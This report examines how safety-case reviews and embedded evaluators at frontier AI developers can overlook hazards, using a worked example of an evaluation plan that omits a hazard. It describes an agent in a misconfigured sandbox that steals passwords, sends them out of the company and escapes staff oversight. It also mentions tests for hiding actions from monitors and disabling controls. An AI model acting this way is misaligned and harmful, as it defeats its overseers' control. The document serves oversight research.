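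DeepMind had also spotted many weaknesses, including at least nine of the defeaters on the team's list. Those nine mostly concern the difficulty of the tests and the strength of oversight. Several of the defeaters that the team added concern the model's surroundings, such as leaked passwords or instructions that supply information the model would otherwise have to work out. This difference fits the idea that authors can criticise what their argument covers and still overlook what it leaves out.

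The review is good evidence that people can find important omissions after reading the developer's argument. It can't show whether reading the argument first made the reviewers miss other hazards, because no comparable team listed hazards before reading it. The reviewers also had advantages that many people checking an AI's draft would lack, including a systematic method, a mandate to find flaws and about four person-months of work. The paper's favourable account of the method is not independent, because co-author Robin Bloomfield helped to develop Assurance 2.0.

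### What the reviewers recommend

The team advises future reviewers to identify routes to harm themselves and then compare them with the developer's. It also advises them to judge how much risk remains, and ideally which parts of the argument are weakest, before reading the developer's view of either. It recommends that reviewers work alone before discussing their findings as a group, so that neither the developer nor a colleague narrows their thinking.

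This advice goes further than the team's own practice, since its members read the safety case before brainstorming routes to harm together. The advice is based on their judgement rather than a test of reading first against brainstorming first, but it agrees with the evidence that favours separate lists.

The team also learned that a group can easily lose individual ideas. When the reviewers returned to their initial doubts after six weeks of structured analysis, they found a few significant points that the analysis had not developed. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Another was that the safety case covers whether a model can scheme, but not how likely it is to do so. A team that keeps each person's first list can compare it with the final report to find such omissions.

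A full review may be too slow for a company that wants to release a model within weeks. The reviewers point out that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and requested DeepMind's missing risk analysis before doing more work. That would save time, but the risk analysis would then frame the rest of the review. To avoid this, one reviewer alone could check that the analysis is complete while the others finish their own lists.

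### What embedded evaluators see first

An outside reviewer with only public documents has little to examine besides the developer's argument. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer and can examine its systems directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

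With this access, evaluators could spend a week studying the systems and interviewing staff, and record the hazards they see, before opening Anthropic's own risk report. But having access doesn't mean they will work in that order.

METR's earlier reviews started from Anthropic's reports. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included a copy of the report with five passages that were left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of it. The internal review may have alerted METR to weaknesses, but it may also have drawn attention towards problems that Anthropic's staff had already found.

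Reviewers who start from the company's report can still disagree with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, that risk was already listed in the report, and reviewers who judge the listed risks independently could still miss a hazard that the developer omits.

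METR has also used a process that starts with its own questions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When METR (2026) later evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to the questionnaire from that project. A questionnaire lets the reviewer choose the topics instead of the developer, but a topic missing from METR's questions could go unexamined at every company that answers them.

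OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations agreed in November to work inside the company. Some of their assignments give them more freedom than others to look for new hazards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and set its own priorities within it. METR will also look for failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Of the four assignments, METR's is the closest to an independent search, although OpenAI's terms limit it to one training run.

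Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has a more defined task. Under OpenAI's terms, it assesses four claims, including "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means covertly working against the developer's intentions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same topics as open questions, such as whether training encourages subversion. The wording might affect how hard people look for contrary evidence, but both versions focus the search on subversion, so people could easily leave out hazards such as an employee accidentally giving an agent too much access.

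Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. This makes it hard for a company to rely on vague assurances, and shows evaluators what evidence would count against a claim. But evaluators also need time to look for hazards that no claim covers, and a schedule built around the claims may not leave enough. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wanted outside assessments both to support its claims and to protect against blind spots.

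The third organisation, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can see safety case documents and use some of their own tests. The published terms don't set an order for these, so Transluce could write down what a good set of tests should cover before it examines OpenAI's. The fourth, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. This might reveal problems nobody had listed, but it is not a general search for hazards.

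GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment. Including permissions would put the employee's mistake in scope even if the developer left it out of the safety case.

### How an omitted hazard becomes a missing test

Suppose a developer plans to use a new model as an agent inside the company and asks an AI to draft the evaluation plan. The AI works from an earlier safety case built on the assumption that a model needs stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It proposes three tests, and the developer runs each 300 times.

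| Hazard | Test | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hides harmful actions from a monitor | Tasks under a monitor | 0 of 300 |
| The agent discovers how staff oversee it and disables a control | Tasks with clues in the company's files | 0 of 300 |
| The agent gets a harmful code change past a reviewer | Proposed code changes | 0 of 300 |
| *Missing from the draft:* a researcher gives the agent excessive access by mistake | None | No result |

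The missing hazard is based on a scenario from the review of DeepMind's safety case. A researcher tests an agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems, but gives it a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds passwords, sends them outside the company and sets itself up where staff can no longer oversee it. The reviewers say stealth and situational awareness would help the agent but are not necessary.

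Because the plan doesn't include this hazard, the engineers build properly isolated sandboxes for the other three. The agent has no powerful account to misuse and no route to the internet, so the engineers can't learn from the logs what it would do if it had either.

More testing would make the developer much more certain about the three listed hazards but would reveal nothing about the fourth. If the runs are independent and representative, 300 runs with no harmful outcomes imply with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by 300). After 3,000 such runs, the limit would fall to about 0.1%. The extra runs could even make an accident more likely, since someone could set the wrong permissions on each new sandbox.

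The final report can then truthfully state that the model passed every planned test, and a reviewer could recalculate all the figures without finding an error. If the AI drafts next year's version from this plan and its results, the omission will carry over, and the passed tests may make the plan look more trustworthy.

To notice the gap, a reviewer needs to compare the plan with something other than the plan's own list of hazards, such as the 11-component model from the DeepMind review. The reviewer would mark which components each test stresses. The three tests would cover the language model, the monitors and the human reviewer, but none would check what happens when the access controls are wrong. The unmarked components would show the reviewer what the tests leave out, but the reviewer would still miss any component absent from the 11-component model.

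An evaluation plan could also list the right hazard but schedule the test too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. Reviewers should therefore check whether a plan covers training and internal use as well as release.

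An AI could help turn a missing hazard into tests, but only after someone has described the hazard. Given the sentence "a researcher gives the agent excessive access by mistake", it could propose different accounts, network settings and tasks to try in a safe simulation. Adding a hazard takes the least work before the developer has built the test environments, which is another reason to collect reviewers' own lists before they see the draft plan.
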